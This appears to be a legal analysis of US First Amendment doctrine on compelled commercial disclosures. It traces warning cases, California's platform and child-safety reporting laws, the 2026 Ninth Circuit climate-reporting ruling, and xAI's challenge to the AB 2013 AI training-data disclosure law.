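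Berkeley's notice told customers about a federal limit on exposure to phone radiation and how they might exceed it. It did not claim that the radiation is dangerous, a point on which scientists and campaigners disagree. Judge Friedland argued in dissent that an ordinary customer would read the notice as a warning that carrying a phone in a pocket is unsafe, which Berkeley had not tried to prove. A trial judge later blocked the ordinance on a separate ground, that it conflicted with federal telecommunications policy.

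Later Ninth Circuit panels have come closer to Friedland's approach, judging warnings by their overall message. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer". One is acrylamide, which forms in foods such as coffee and potato chips when they are roasted, baked or fried. California listed it largely because it causes cancer in laboratory animals, although studies of people's diets had not established a similar effect. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against new lawsuits to enforce the acrylamide warning. The judges thought shoppers would take "known" to mean that scientists had established that acrylamide causes cancer in humans, whereas under the statute animal evidence can be enough. In 2025 a trial judge made the injunction permanent.

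The case over glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, went further. In 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and several foreign regulators have concluded it is unlikely to cause cancer. California eventually proposed a warning that reported both positions. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected even that version by two votes to one, although each of its sentences was accurate. The majority reasoned that a cancer warning still suggests the product is dangerous, which reputable authorities disputed. The warning then failed intermediate scrutiny because California could publicize its views without making sellers carry them.

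This is hard to reconcile with the phone case. Both notices accurately reported what official bodies had concluded, and both implied a danger that many experts doubted. One difference is that Berkeley cited the limits set by the federal agency that regulates phones, whereas California relied mainly on one agency's classification, which the federal pesticide regulator rejects. That may explain the different results, but it means that a state cannot assume courts will uphold a warning because it is literally accurate, or even because it is balanced. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly conclude that Ninth Circuit panels have not confined *NIFLA* to heated political controversies.

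A warning can be much more forceful where the science is settled. In 2020 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted 11 cigarette warnings, each with a sentence and a realistic color picture. One shows a woman with a large tumor on her neck beside the words "Smoking causes head and neck cancer". The warnings were to cover the top half of the front and back of every pack. Tobacco companies objected, and a trial judge agreed, that the pictures were designed to provoke emotion and that viewers could interpret them in several ways.

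In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, unanimously reversed. It applied *Zauderer* and upheld the warnings. The judges held that a picture can state a fact, and that a true statement does not become controversial because it upsets people or discourages them from buying. By their account, a statement is controversial if its truth is unsettled or if its subject raises a live political dispute. The harms of smoking did not qualify under either heading. (In January 2025 a trial judge put the rule on hold again, for reasons of administrative law.)

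The D.C. Circuit had rejected an earlier set of cigarette pictures in 2012, partly because it saw them as attempts to frighten people into quitting. The FDA's later pictures illustrated specific diseases more closely, which probably helped them in court. The Fifth Circuit has also rejected some warnings. Earlier in March 2024, it had blocked a Texas requirement that pornographic websites display state health warnings, including one describing pornography as potentially addictive. It found those claims too contentious for review under *Zauderer*.

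### Three meanings of "controversial"

Judges and lawyers use "controversial" to describe disputes over truth, science or politics, often without saying which they mean. The differences matter because a statement can be controversial in one sense but not in another.

In his 2015 dissent, Judge Srinivasan read "uncontroversial" to mean that a statement's truth is not in dispute. Under this reading, a disclosure is open to objection when it may be false or misleading, and a government can meet that objection by correcting the wording. The D.C. Circuit majority objected that "uncontroversial" must add something to "purely factual". This argument is weaker than it looks, because "purely factual" could serve a separate purpose, which is to exclude opinions.

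A disclosure about disputed science is harder to fix by rewording. The balanced glyphosate warning described the disagreement accurately but still failed, because the judges looked beyond its literal wording to the danger it implied. No court has said how much scientific agreement a warning needs under this approach. Near-unanimity among experts is enough, as the cigarette case shows, and a warning that most regulators contradict will probably fail. The threshold is unclear for new risks on which evidence is thin and specialists are divided, which are often the risks a legislature most wants companies to disclose. If scientific doubt can defeat a disclosure law, companies also have a reason to encourage that doubt.

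Courts can treat a required statement as controversial because its subject is politically disputed, even when everyone accepts the statement as true, as with the notice about free or low-cost abortions. In *CTIA*, the Ninth Circuit read "controversial" narrowly by asking whether the law made a company take a side. A court that asks only whether the subject is divisive will reject many more laws. Under that test, accurate figures on a factory's emissions would be controversial because climate policy is, even though publishing them does not commit the company to a position. Statements about catastrophic risks from AI could face both scientific and political objections.

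### Reports on what a platform counts as hate speech

In the summer of 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked two California reporting requirements under strict scrutiny because they made companies express opinions. It did so even though reporting laws usually let companies write their own words, which looks less intrusive than requiring a label or warning written by the state. The same three judges heard both cases on July 17, and Judge Milan Smith wrote both decisions.

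One case concerned Assembly Bill 587, a 2022 law that required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the state attorney general twice a year. Each company had to state whether its terms defined each of six categories, and provide any definitions: harassment, racist or hateful speech, extremist content, false or misleading information, foreign political interference and the distribution of controlled drugs. It also had to describe its policies on these categories and count the posts it had flagged, removed or restricted under each. Companies faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day for omissions and misstatements.

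X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, asked for a preliminary injunction. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused. He reasoned that the law only required companies to identify policies they already had. He also quoted *CTIA* for the point that a connection with a controversial issue does not make a report controversial.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a Ninth Circuit panel reversed, holding that the category reports were not commercial speech and that *Zauderer* therefore did not apply. The reports were not advertisements, and companies had no economic motive for making them. More importantly, they went beyond the terms on which a company offers its service and revealed its opinions about those terms. Deciding whether a post about election fraud is misinformation, or whether a campus protest slogan is hate speech, means taking a position on a fraught public question.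 California called the law a transparency measure. The panel asked "transparency into what?" and gave the example of a law requiring a platform to publish its managers' political affiliations. Some users would want that information, but their interest would not make it commercial speech.

The panel then applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the reports could pass it. The panel said that consumers would still learn something useful if companies disclosed whether they moderated certain categories of content, without defining the categories, or published a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. In a footnote, it declined to say whether laws requiring this would be constitutional. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, objects that alternatives are not real alternatives if they might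 be unconstitutional too. Goldman had opposed the bill and sees little to like in such laws, but the criticism is fair, because a legislature that followed the panel's advice could lose again.

The panel's account of opinion is also very broad. A platform with no rule on disinformation could have reported that it had none. The judges thought this made no real difference, because declining to define a category is also a position and would also attract criticism. By that logic, nearly any question about a company's policies elicits an opinion. A shop that reports its refund policy reveals what it considers a fair refund, yet no court would apply strict scrutiny to that. The subject matter must therefore explain much of the panel's decision, and the judges repeatedly return to it, describing the topics as "intensely debated and politically fraught".

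EPIC's *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2024), which supported the law, argued that a company challenging a transparency law should have to show that disclosure actually burdens or chills its speech. According to the brief, X had shown neither an administrative burden nor public retaliation, and its fear that the attorney general would use the reports to press for different moderation was hypothetical. The panel did not require such evidence from X, because once it had classified the speech as noncommercial, California had to justify the law. The state later agreed to a judgment against the provisions that the panel had found likely unconstitutional.

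### Reports on harm to children

The other case came from the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, also passed in 2022. Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a business had to write a report on the risks its data practices posed to them. The report had to address eight questions where they applied. Several were about whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, contacts or conduct. Others covered whether algorithms or targeted advertising could harm them, whether features prolonged use, and how the service handled sensitive personal information. The business then had to make a timed plan to reduce those risks before children used the service.

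In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected California's argument that a company could estimate the risk of exposure to harmful material without deciding what was harmful. The court used the state's own example, in which a student researches eating disorders for school and may then see more posts on the subject because the platform has profiled her interests. The court reasoned that a company cannot call this a risk until it has decided which posts about eating disorders are harmful. It held that such an opinion is neither commercial speech nor "purely factual and uncontroversial". The judges were also troubled by the duty to reduce the risks, which they believed made companies act as censors for the state.

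The requirement failed strict scrutiny. California could instead have encouraged voluntary content filters, taught parents and children to use them, and enforced existing criminal laws. It could also have required disclosures about data practices and product design without referring to harmful content. The panel added that the questions on design and data were too general to help a business identify which practices hurt children.

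The panel limited the reach of its decision. A group defending the law had warned that other risk-assessment rules would be struck down too, including one under California's general privacy statute. The panel called that concern misguided. It contrasted the children's reports with a regulation under the privacy statute that requires large data businesses to disclose how many requests they receive to see, correct or delete personal information. It described that disclosure as purely factual. It also wrote that a duty to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" to the government "might not create a problem". It objected to the children's reports because the risk they had to address was exposure to disfavored speech. The panel left open whether a shorter report, confined to features that prolong use or to the handling of sensitive data, would survive.

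A defender of AI risk assessments will quote that passage, although "might not" is not a holding. An opponent will answer that the panel also objected to "highly subjective opinions" and vague questions, which can appear in a report about any kind of risk.

The Fifth Circuit treated required ratings similarly in January 2024. A Texas law made booksellers rate the books they sold to schools as "sexually explicit", "sexually relevant" or neither. The state defended the ratings as factual, but the court upheld a preliminary injunction because a bookseller had to weigh many factors, including community standards, for each title. As in the Illinois game case, the statute gave detailed criteria, but applying them still required judgment.

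### Can a state require existing policies?

The *X Corp.* panel said that a company's terms of service and existing moderation policies "may be commercial speech". It expressly did not decide whether California could require companies to submit their terms and describe, without reference to particular categories, how they enforce them. It also did not rule on the duty to post the terms publicly, because X had not appealed that part of the trial judge's decision. Sokhansanj and Arnold go further than the panel did when they read the opinion as suggesting that a state may require companies to disclose their terms and existing moderation policies.

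Still, both opinions offer some support for the idea. The *X Corp.* panel distinguished laws in Texas and Florida that made platforms disclose their moderation standards or high-level statistics without singling out controversial topics. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit considered a separate rule requiring businesses to present their privacy information, terms and community standards in clear language suited to children. It thought most of the required speech would often be factual and noncontroversial, and lifted the injunction against that rule.

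A law that requires a company to disclose an existing document, such as an AI developer's safety framework, therefore has better prospects than one that makes the company reorganize its views under headings chosen by the state. A state cannot rely entirely on this distinction, though, because the *X Corp.* panel also said that an opinion does not become commercial speech when a company writes it into a policy.

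### Rulings and justices since 2024

Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts may be distinguishing, without saying so, between disclosures that imply a product is harmful, which they distrust, and those that tell users how it works. The acrylamide and glyphosate cases fit this account, but the cigarette and phone warnings both implied harm and survived free-speech challenges. The category reports in *X Corp.* also don't fit, because they were mostly about how a platform worked and the challenge to them succeeded. The results are better explained by whether the company must endorse a contested conclusion or give its own judgment on a divisive subject.

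Decisions in 2025 and 2026 have limited the two reporting cases without overruling them. When the Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's drug-price law in 2025, it accepted that a state can make a company explain a business decision, at least when the explanation concerns the price of a specific product. In 2026 the children's design code returned to the same Ninth Circuit panel, which kept the block on the harm reports but lifted the injunction against the law as a whole. The second *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* explained that a challenger who attacks a law in all its applications, rather than as applied to one company, must show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the rest. NetChoice had met that standard for the harm reports because they all raised the same problem. The distinction between fact and opinion has also come up in the Ninth Circuit in a challenge to California's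 climate-reporting laws.

The Supreme Court has not explained what "uncontroversial" means. Justice Thomas, who wrote *NIFLA*, wrote separately in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about the Texas and Florida social media laws, that the Court should reconsider *Zauderer* itself. He doubts its premise that forcing someone to disclose a fact is a much smaller intrusion than silencing them. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, predicted he would be pleased that the court in *X Corp.* had refused to apply *Zauderer*'s lenient test.

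No other justice joined that opinion. The majority in *Moody*, citing *Zauderer*, told the lower courts to ask whether the states unduly burdened expression by requiring platforms to explain individual removals. Justice Kavanaugh's position is less clear. In his separate opinion in the meat-label case, he wrote that it was "unclear how we should assess" whether a required disclosure is controversial.

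## Where did the Ninth Circuit divide California's climate reports in 2026?

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* on two California laws that make large companies report on climate change. It let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It held that the requirements to report on climate risk and on emissions by suppliers and customers probably violate the First Amendment.

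As in 2015, only part of a reporting regime survived. But this time the challengers objected to every disclosure on free-speech grounds, so the Ninth Circuit had to decide, at least provisionally, whether the disclosures it left in place were constitutional.

### Two laws and three kinds of emissions

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws in October 2023. Senate Bill 253 requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. Senate Bill 261 has a $500 million revenue threshold and requires a public report every two years on the company's financial risks from climate change. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) cites an estimate from the opinion that the first law covers about 1,971 companies and the second about 2,675. Both laws apply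 to private and publicly traded companies.

SB 253 divides emissions into three "scopes", a scheme that dates from a 2001 accounting standard called the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Condon, in the UC Davis Law Review, illustrates them with the retailer Target:

- Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, such as the natural gas that heats Target's buildings and the fuel in its delivery vehicles.
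- Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, such as the electricity that keeps its store lights on.
- Scope 3 covers other emissions up and down the chain, from the independent factory that made the shoes on Target's shelves to the gasoline customers burn on the way to buy them.

A company can work out most of its Scope 1 and 2 emissions from its own fuel and electricity bills. For Scope 3, it needs estimates or data from other businesses. The same ton of carbon dioxide can appear in several reports, since the shoe factory's Scope 1 emissions are part of Target's Scope 3. Companies had to file their first Scope 1 and 2 figures by November 10, 2026, the day after the ruling. Scope 3 was to follow in 2027.

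### How the case reached the Ninth Circuit

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued in 2024. They argued that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened interstate commerce. The 2026 ruling concerns only the compelled-speech argument.

In August 2025 Judge Otis Wright of the federal trial court in Los Angeles refused to block SB 253 or SB 261, both of which he considered regulations of commercial speech. Latham & Watkins' *Federal Court Rejects Preliminary Injunction Against California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2025) notes that he applied the lenient test for "factual and noncontroversial" statements only to SB 253. He thought SB 261 would probably pass a stricter test, although he accepted that some applications of the laws might fail.

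The groups wanted an order before the first climate-risk reports were due on January 1, 2026. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*, they told the Ninth Circuit that the laws would make companies "speak the State's preferred views on climate change". When the court would not promise a decision by early November, they applied to the Supreme Court. On November 18, before the justices had acted, the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 and left SB 253 in force. The groups withdrew their application the same day. Skadden's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes the full two-sentence order, which gives no reasons.

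Judges Jacqueline Nguyen, Mark Bennett and Kiyo Matsumoto heard the appeal in January 2026. The Chamber's lawyer argued that the reports could not be commercial speech because they had nothing to do with a specific advertisement or sale, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws*. The state replied that investors needed the information and that many companies already published it voluntarily. *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*, from the law firm FBT Gibbons, suggested that the judges were looking for a line between standardized figures and narrative. That prediction was only half right, because the court ruled against requiring Scope 3 emissions reports, which also consist of standardized figures.

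### A company's own emissions

The panel voted two to one to let California require companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions. Nguyen, writing for the majority, classified the figures as commercial speech because they are "factual information on emissions generated through the reporting entities' own operations" and because they bear on "capital transactions", meaning decisions to invest (quoted in WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). She compared them to product warnings, since an investor who sees high emissions may expect lower returns.

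The Ninth Circuit took a broad view of commercial speech when it held that a company's yearly emissions report probably qualifies, although the report is neither an advertisement nor a label. The D.C. Circuit had left open in 2015 whether a yearly report on a company's website was commercial speech. Oregon's drug-price law, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in 2025, required information about particular products with particular prices. An emissions total describes a whole company, and the transaction in question is a sale of shares or a loan.

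The panel then applied intermediate scrutiny. It accepted that California had a substantial interest in giving investors accurate data and in reducing emissions, and that the figures directly advanced both. On emissions, it credited studies that found them lower under mandatory reporting. The Chamber argued the law was too broad because the state could have covered only publicly traded companies or estimated emissions itself. The majority rejected both arguments. The second is weak in any case, because a company knows how much fuel it burned and the state would have to guess.

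California also claimed a third interest, preventing misleading speech, arguing that some companies present themselves as environmentally responsible in ways that deceive consumers. The court rejected this argument. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court found no evidence that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. It also did not think that a company necessarily deceives anyone by lobbying against climate legislation while using green branding. The Scope 1 and 2 requirements survived without this interest, but a judge who limits *Zauderer* to correcting deception would have no ground for applying its lenient test to them.

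The panel did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because the figures passed the harder test of intermediate scrutiny. The ruling therefore does not settle whether an accurate figure becomes "controversial" when the public is divided over its subject, as the Supreme Court's clinic-notice decision might suggest. That question is now less urgent for states in the Ninth Circuit, because a state with good evidence can win under intermediate scrutiny even if a court would consider the topic too divisive for *Zauderer*.

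### Why it mattered that nobody had to admit fault

The majority distinguished these reports from the ones the Ninth Circuit had blocked in 2024, which concerned hate speech on social media and harm to children online. It pointed out that SB 253 does not require a company to "attribute culpability", to give its emissions any moral significance or to endorse the state's climate policy. A company can criticize the policy in the same filing that reports its emissions.

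Judge Randolph reasoned similarly in the 2015 ruling. He objected to the conflict-minerals phrase because it forced companies to confess blame, which reporting tons of emissions does not do. Under both decisions, a disclosure requirement is much more likely to be upheld if it covers only the underlying facts than if it also dictates a judgment about them.

The two rulings are harder to reconcile on how readers will interpret a disclosure. Campaigners will use a high emissions figure to blame the company, and California hoped that reporting would reduce emissions, no doubt partly through that kind of pressure. Randolph was suspicious of disclosures meant to work this way. The *Sanchez* majority considered what the company was required to say, not how others might interpret it, which is closer to Judge Srinivasan's approach in his 2015 dissent.

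### Emissions by suppliers and customers

The Scope 3 reporting requirement failed because the figures mostly describe what others do. The court said they concern "diffuse third-party conduct" and are "insufficiently tethered to the reporting entity's own operations and capital transactions" to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny.

The court assumed for the sake of argument that California's interests were compelling, and found that the requirement was not narrowly tailored to either of them. Morrison Foerster's summary gives the steps:

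1. Suppliers, contractors and customers hold the data, so a company must either collect it from them or estimate it from industry averages and similar substitutes.
2. Neither method is accurate enough to justify compulsion when California could encourage voluntary reporting or produce estimates of its own.
3. The effect of Scope 3 emissions on a company's financial risk is too remote to matter much to investors.
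4. The state had offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

The court accepted state estimates as a substitute for companies' Scope 3 figures but not for their Scope 1 and 2 figures. The difference is that a company has no special knowledge of how far its customers drive. If the company and the state would both rely on the same averages, the state can calculate the emissions itself without compelling the company to speak.

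The third step is more doubtful. The Environmental Defense Fund, which supported the laws in court, reports that nearly 70 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, already publish Scope 3 figures (EDF, 2026). They would be unlikely to do so if no investor cared. A retailer whose suppliers burn a lot of coal, for example, could face higher costs if governments tax carbon. But the statistic also supports the Chamber's case, since it suggests that voluntary reporting works, at least among the largest listed companies. It is little evidence about the many smaller or private companies that SB 253 also covers.

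At the hearing, the Chamber had made an argument closer to the 2015 reasoning. According to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261*, the Chamber claimed that the law forces companies to take responsibility for emissions attributable to the businesses they deal with. On that view, listing a supplier's emissions under one's own name is a kind of confession. The court gave narrower reasons for treating Scope 3 differently, based on the distance between the figures and the company's operations and financing.

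If the line is drawn at a company's own operations, what the company must report depends on how it organizes its business. If Target sold its delivery trucks and hired a trucking firm, emissions from the same diesel would move from Scope 1 to Scope 3, and Target would no longer have to report them. The trucking firm would have to report them only if it was large enough for the law to cover it.

The holding also bears on the part of the conflict-minerals rule that nobody challenged on free-speech grounds. A conflict minerals report mostly describes third parties, such as mines and smelters, and a company that objected to it today in the Ninth Circuit would certainly cite *Sanchez*. The government's best answer would be that the tin is physically in the product on sale, whereas the gasoline a shopper burns is not. That distinction is reasonable, but the *Sanchez* panel made no exception for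 emissions from making the goods a company sells, which are also tied to a product. The supply-chain disclosures survived in 2015, but that is therefore even weaker evidence that they are constitutional than it was before November 2026.

### Forecasts and value judgments

All three judges agreed that SB 261 would probably fail. They held that the climate-risk reports were not commercial speech because the law required "subjective ideological assessments" and made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question". A company would have to predict things like new legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. It would also have to use a framework chosen by the state to say how climate change should affect its business model and strategy. The court described these as "value-laden" judgments on a "politically fraught" subject (Stempel 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing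 climate disclosure laws*, Reuters). The Ninth Circuit also used the phrase "politically fraught" in its 2024 decision on social media reports.

Supporters of SB 261 had told the court that the law required companies to report facts and did not make them give opinions on climate change. That is surely right for some of the content. A company can report that three of its warehouses stand on a flood plain without taking a political position. It is harder to do so when forecasting which climate laws a legislature will pass, or when stating how the company ought to respond.

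Applying strict scrutiny, the court found that California could have offered incentives for voluntary disclosure or reduced emissions by regulating them directly. The First Amendment test compares burdens on speech, so an emissions limit, which compels no speech, counts as less restrictive than a required report, even though many companies would find the limit far more burdensome.

The weakness of this part of the decision is that it objects to both prediction and value judgments on a political subject without making clear whether either objection would be enough alone. Prediction alone can hardly be enough, because public companies already make many forecasts when they describe their main business risks, including lawsuits and changes in the law, in annual reports to the SEC. On a narrower reading, SB 261 failed because the forecasts it required were about a divisive subject, were only loosely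 connected with any transaction, and came with questions about what the company should do. How much of this applies to laws that make AI developers assess catastrophic risks depends largely on which reading later courts adopt.

### What is still undecided

*Sanchez* is a ruling on a preliminary injunction, and the trial court has not yet entered judgment on either law. California can still produce better evidence on Scope 3, and the business groups can still try to show that even Scope 1 and 2 reporting is unconstitutional. Meanwhile, the panel's view of what counts as commercial speech binds trial judges in the Ninth Circuit.

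The most immediate question is severability, or whether a court can remove the unconstitutional part of a statute and enforce the rest. The panel sent this question back to Judge Wright, who had not needed to consider it because he had blocked nothing. If he finds that the Scope 3 provision cannot be separated from the rest of SB 253, the requirements that survived on appeal would probably become unenforceable too. Under California law, severability depends on whether the remaining text makes sense, whether it works independently, and whether the legislature would have wanted it without the missing part.

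The first two conditions look easy to meet. The statute defines the scopes separately and scheduled Scope 3 reporting to begin a year after reporting on Scopes 1 and 2. The third condition is more open to argument, because a legislator might have thought that a climate law that left out supply chains would miss most of the problem. But it seems unlikely that a legislature that wanted all three figures would have preferred no figures to having only Scopes 1 and 2.

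Judge Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked both laws entirely. The holding on Scopes 1 and 2 is the part of the ruling most vulnerable to being overturned, because only two of the three judges supported it. One of those two, Matsumoto, is a visiting trial judge from Brooklyn who would have no vote on whether the full Ninth Circuit should rehear the case. WilmerHale put the deadline for a rehearing petition at about November 23. The Dispute Index's timeline, updated on November 23, still ended with the ruling.

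Neither side got all it wanted. Stempel quotes Daryl Joseffer, who heads the Chamber's litigation arm, calling the decision an "important victory" over the "most onerous" requirements. He said the Chamber would seek permanent injunctions. The sustainability nonprofit Ceres reaffirmed its support for the laws on the day of the ruling. *Corporations Win “Free Speech” Right To Hide Pollution* (2026), a headline posted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), overstates the result, since companies must still report the pollution from their own operations. The criticism in the summary beneath it is fairer, that the ruling shields companies' biggest sources of emissions. For a retailer like Target, buildings and trucks probably account for a small share of its total emissions.

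The Supreme Court could also unsettle the ruling without hearing this case. The drug companies' pending petition against Oregon concerns the interest in correcting "information asymmetries", one of the two interests supporting the Scope 1 and 2 holding. If the justices grant the petition and decide that this interest is not enough, California would have to rely on its evidence that reporting reduces emissions, and would also have to defend the panel's view that a company's report to investors is commercial speech.

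## How has the first challenge to an AI disclosure law fared?

xAI has so far failed to block California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). The company sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for central California, refused to stop the state from enforcing it. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard argument on November 18. AB 2013 concerns training data rather than safety, but the legal test the Ninth Circuit chooses will guide trial judges in any challenge to California's law on frontier safety disclosures.

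### What developers must publish about training data

AB 2013 covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) and offers it to Californians, even for free. It applies to systems released since January 1, 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out that the law has no exception for small companies and no general exception for models that anyone can download. It exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only for flying aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal bodies.

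Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites. The statute lists twelve topics, which come down to the following:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- the types of data and the number of data points, for which a range will do;
- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose;
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
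- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why;
- the period of collection, whether it is continuing, and when the developer first used the data;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which a computer generates, to build the system.

The list is not exhaustive, and the statute sets no level of detail for a high-level summary. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted in January that the attorney general had issued no guidance. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition statute.

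The law does not require developers to hand over their datasets, source code or algorithms, or to list the individual works they trained on. An illustrator who wonders whether xAI's model Grok was trained on her drawings may find a source and a time period to look into, but she won't find out whether her drawings were used. The law also does not require developers to publish test results, describe dangerous capabilities or report on bias.

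OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries. OpenAI's is very general. It groups the data for all the company's systems into public material, partner data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives 2018 as the approximate start of collection. xAI also posted a limited disclosure as a precaution, but fears the state will find it inadequate.

### xAI's free-speech argument

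xAI claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague, but its free-speech claim matters most for other disclosure laws. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives two reasons for applying strict scrutiny. One is that AB 2013 dictates the content of speech. The company compares it to the rules for fundraisers in *Riley*, for pregnancy clinics in *NIFLA* and for social media companies in *X Corp.*

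Every disclosure law dictates content, but the motion never cites *Zauderer* or explains why a summary of a product's training data is not commercial speech.

xAI's other argument is that the law discriminates by viewpoint. It cites the exemptions and a legislative analysis that describes the law as a way to "identify and mitigate biases". Models reach their conclusions from their training data, so in xAI's view California is trying to influence what Grok says by exposing the data it learned from. Sokhansanj finds the exemptions argument weak, and it is hard to see what opinion a legislature favors by exempting aircraft software. The bias argument is more serious because it at least identifies a political motive, but a developer can comply without saying anything about bias.

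xAI also argues that the law would fail intermediate scrutiny. Customers care how well a model performs, it says, and few could judge a model from the size or origin of its datasets, whereas rivals could use the same facts to copy it. The law also covers old models that hardly anyone uses. xAI says its own "model cards" are more useful to customers. These are reports on how a model performs in tests, including tests for political bias.

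This argument could hurt AI developers in later cases, because if customers benefit from test results, a state has a good reason to require them. Elsewhere in the motion, xAI complains that AB 2013 does not require developers to warn the public about their products' risks. A state could quote that complaint to defend a safety-disclosure law.

### Judge Bernal's ruling of March 4

Bernal held that the summaries are probably commercial speech. He read Ninth Circuit precedent to mean that a required disclosure can be commercial speech without proposing a sale, if it informs people about "actual or potential" transactions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints his example of a customer who wants to know whether a developer trained its model on certain medical data before relying on its answers. He did not consider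 that interest political. He accepted that some people might choose a model for the perceived politics of its training data, but thought they were entitled to do so.

Bernal was not persuaded that California wanted to control what models say. xAI had quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but it came from a labor federation that supported the bill. Bernal found no sign in the statute itself of a plan to censor or regulate models because of their data.

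He then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the disclosures factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, as *Zauderer* requires. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He attributed the argument for applying *Zauderer* to xAI, although according to Sokhansanj, xAI's complaint had urged courts to narrow *Zauderer* so that it would not reach laws like AB 2013.

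This is the weakest step in the ruling. In *CTIA*, the phone-radiation case, the Ninth Circuit expressly held that *Zauderer* applies even when a law is not meant to prevent deception, and Bernal had to follow that holding. He relied on *Milavetz*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision, but the Ninth Circuit decided *CTIA* nine years later.

Applying intermediate scrutiny, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything from the summaries. But he left open whether the law requires more disclosure than necessary. Evidence might show that the summaries do little to help people with important decisions, or that California could inform them in a less intrusive way. He also noted that consumer curiosity is generally not a sufficient interest by itself, but that the state might have other interests.

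The judge concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but not a likelihood, and denied the injunction. In effect, he counted the lack of evidence against xAI because it sought the injunction. Another judge could have counted it against California, because the state has to prove each element of intermediate scrutiny.

A summary as general as OpenAI's places little burden on the developer but isn't very informative for customers. If California's attorney general insists on more detail to make the summaries useful, xAI will have a better argument that the law is too burdensome.

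### What each side argues on appeal

xAI filed its appeal, No. 26-1591, on March 17, and Bernal paused the rest of the case until the Ninth Circuit rules. Developers must comply in the meantime. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that xAI's opening brief calls the ruling "flawed from top to bottom".

California responded in July that the law requires disclosure of facts that help people choose between AI models, and called this "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also says xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. It wants the court to apply *Zauderer* rather than the stricter test that Bernal used, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

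Several groups filed supporting briefs for the state. The most detailed answer to xAI comes from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups. xAI argues on appeal that speech is commercial only if it does no more than propose a transaction, citing *United Foods*, the mushroom case. The nonprofit points out that the Supreme Court wrote "usually defined" in that passage and that xAI left out "usually". The Ninth Circuit has gone beyond that definition several times, so xAI may be preparing this argument for the Supreme Court.

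xAI also objects that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. The judges in *X Corp.* did count the lack of a motive against California. A year later, though, the Ninth Circuit explained in the Oregon drug-price case that product disclosures are often commercial speech even when they hurt the seller. That must be right, since no food company volunteers the amount of saturated fat in its products unless it is low.

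A better argument for xAI is that the Oregon law made companies report to a state agency, whereas AB 2013 makes them publish. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replies that the agency publishes the information anyway. But the agency withholds trade secrets, and AB 2013 has no exception for them. This difference helps xAI's property claim more than its free-speech claim, because withholding trade secrets does not make a report more commercial.

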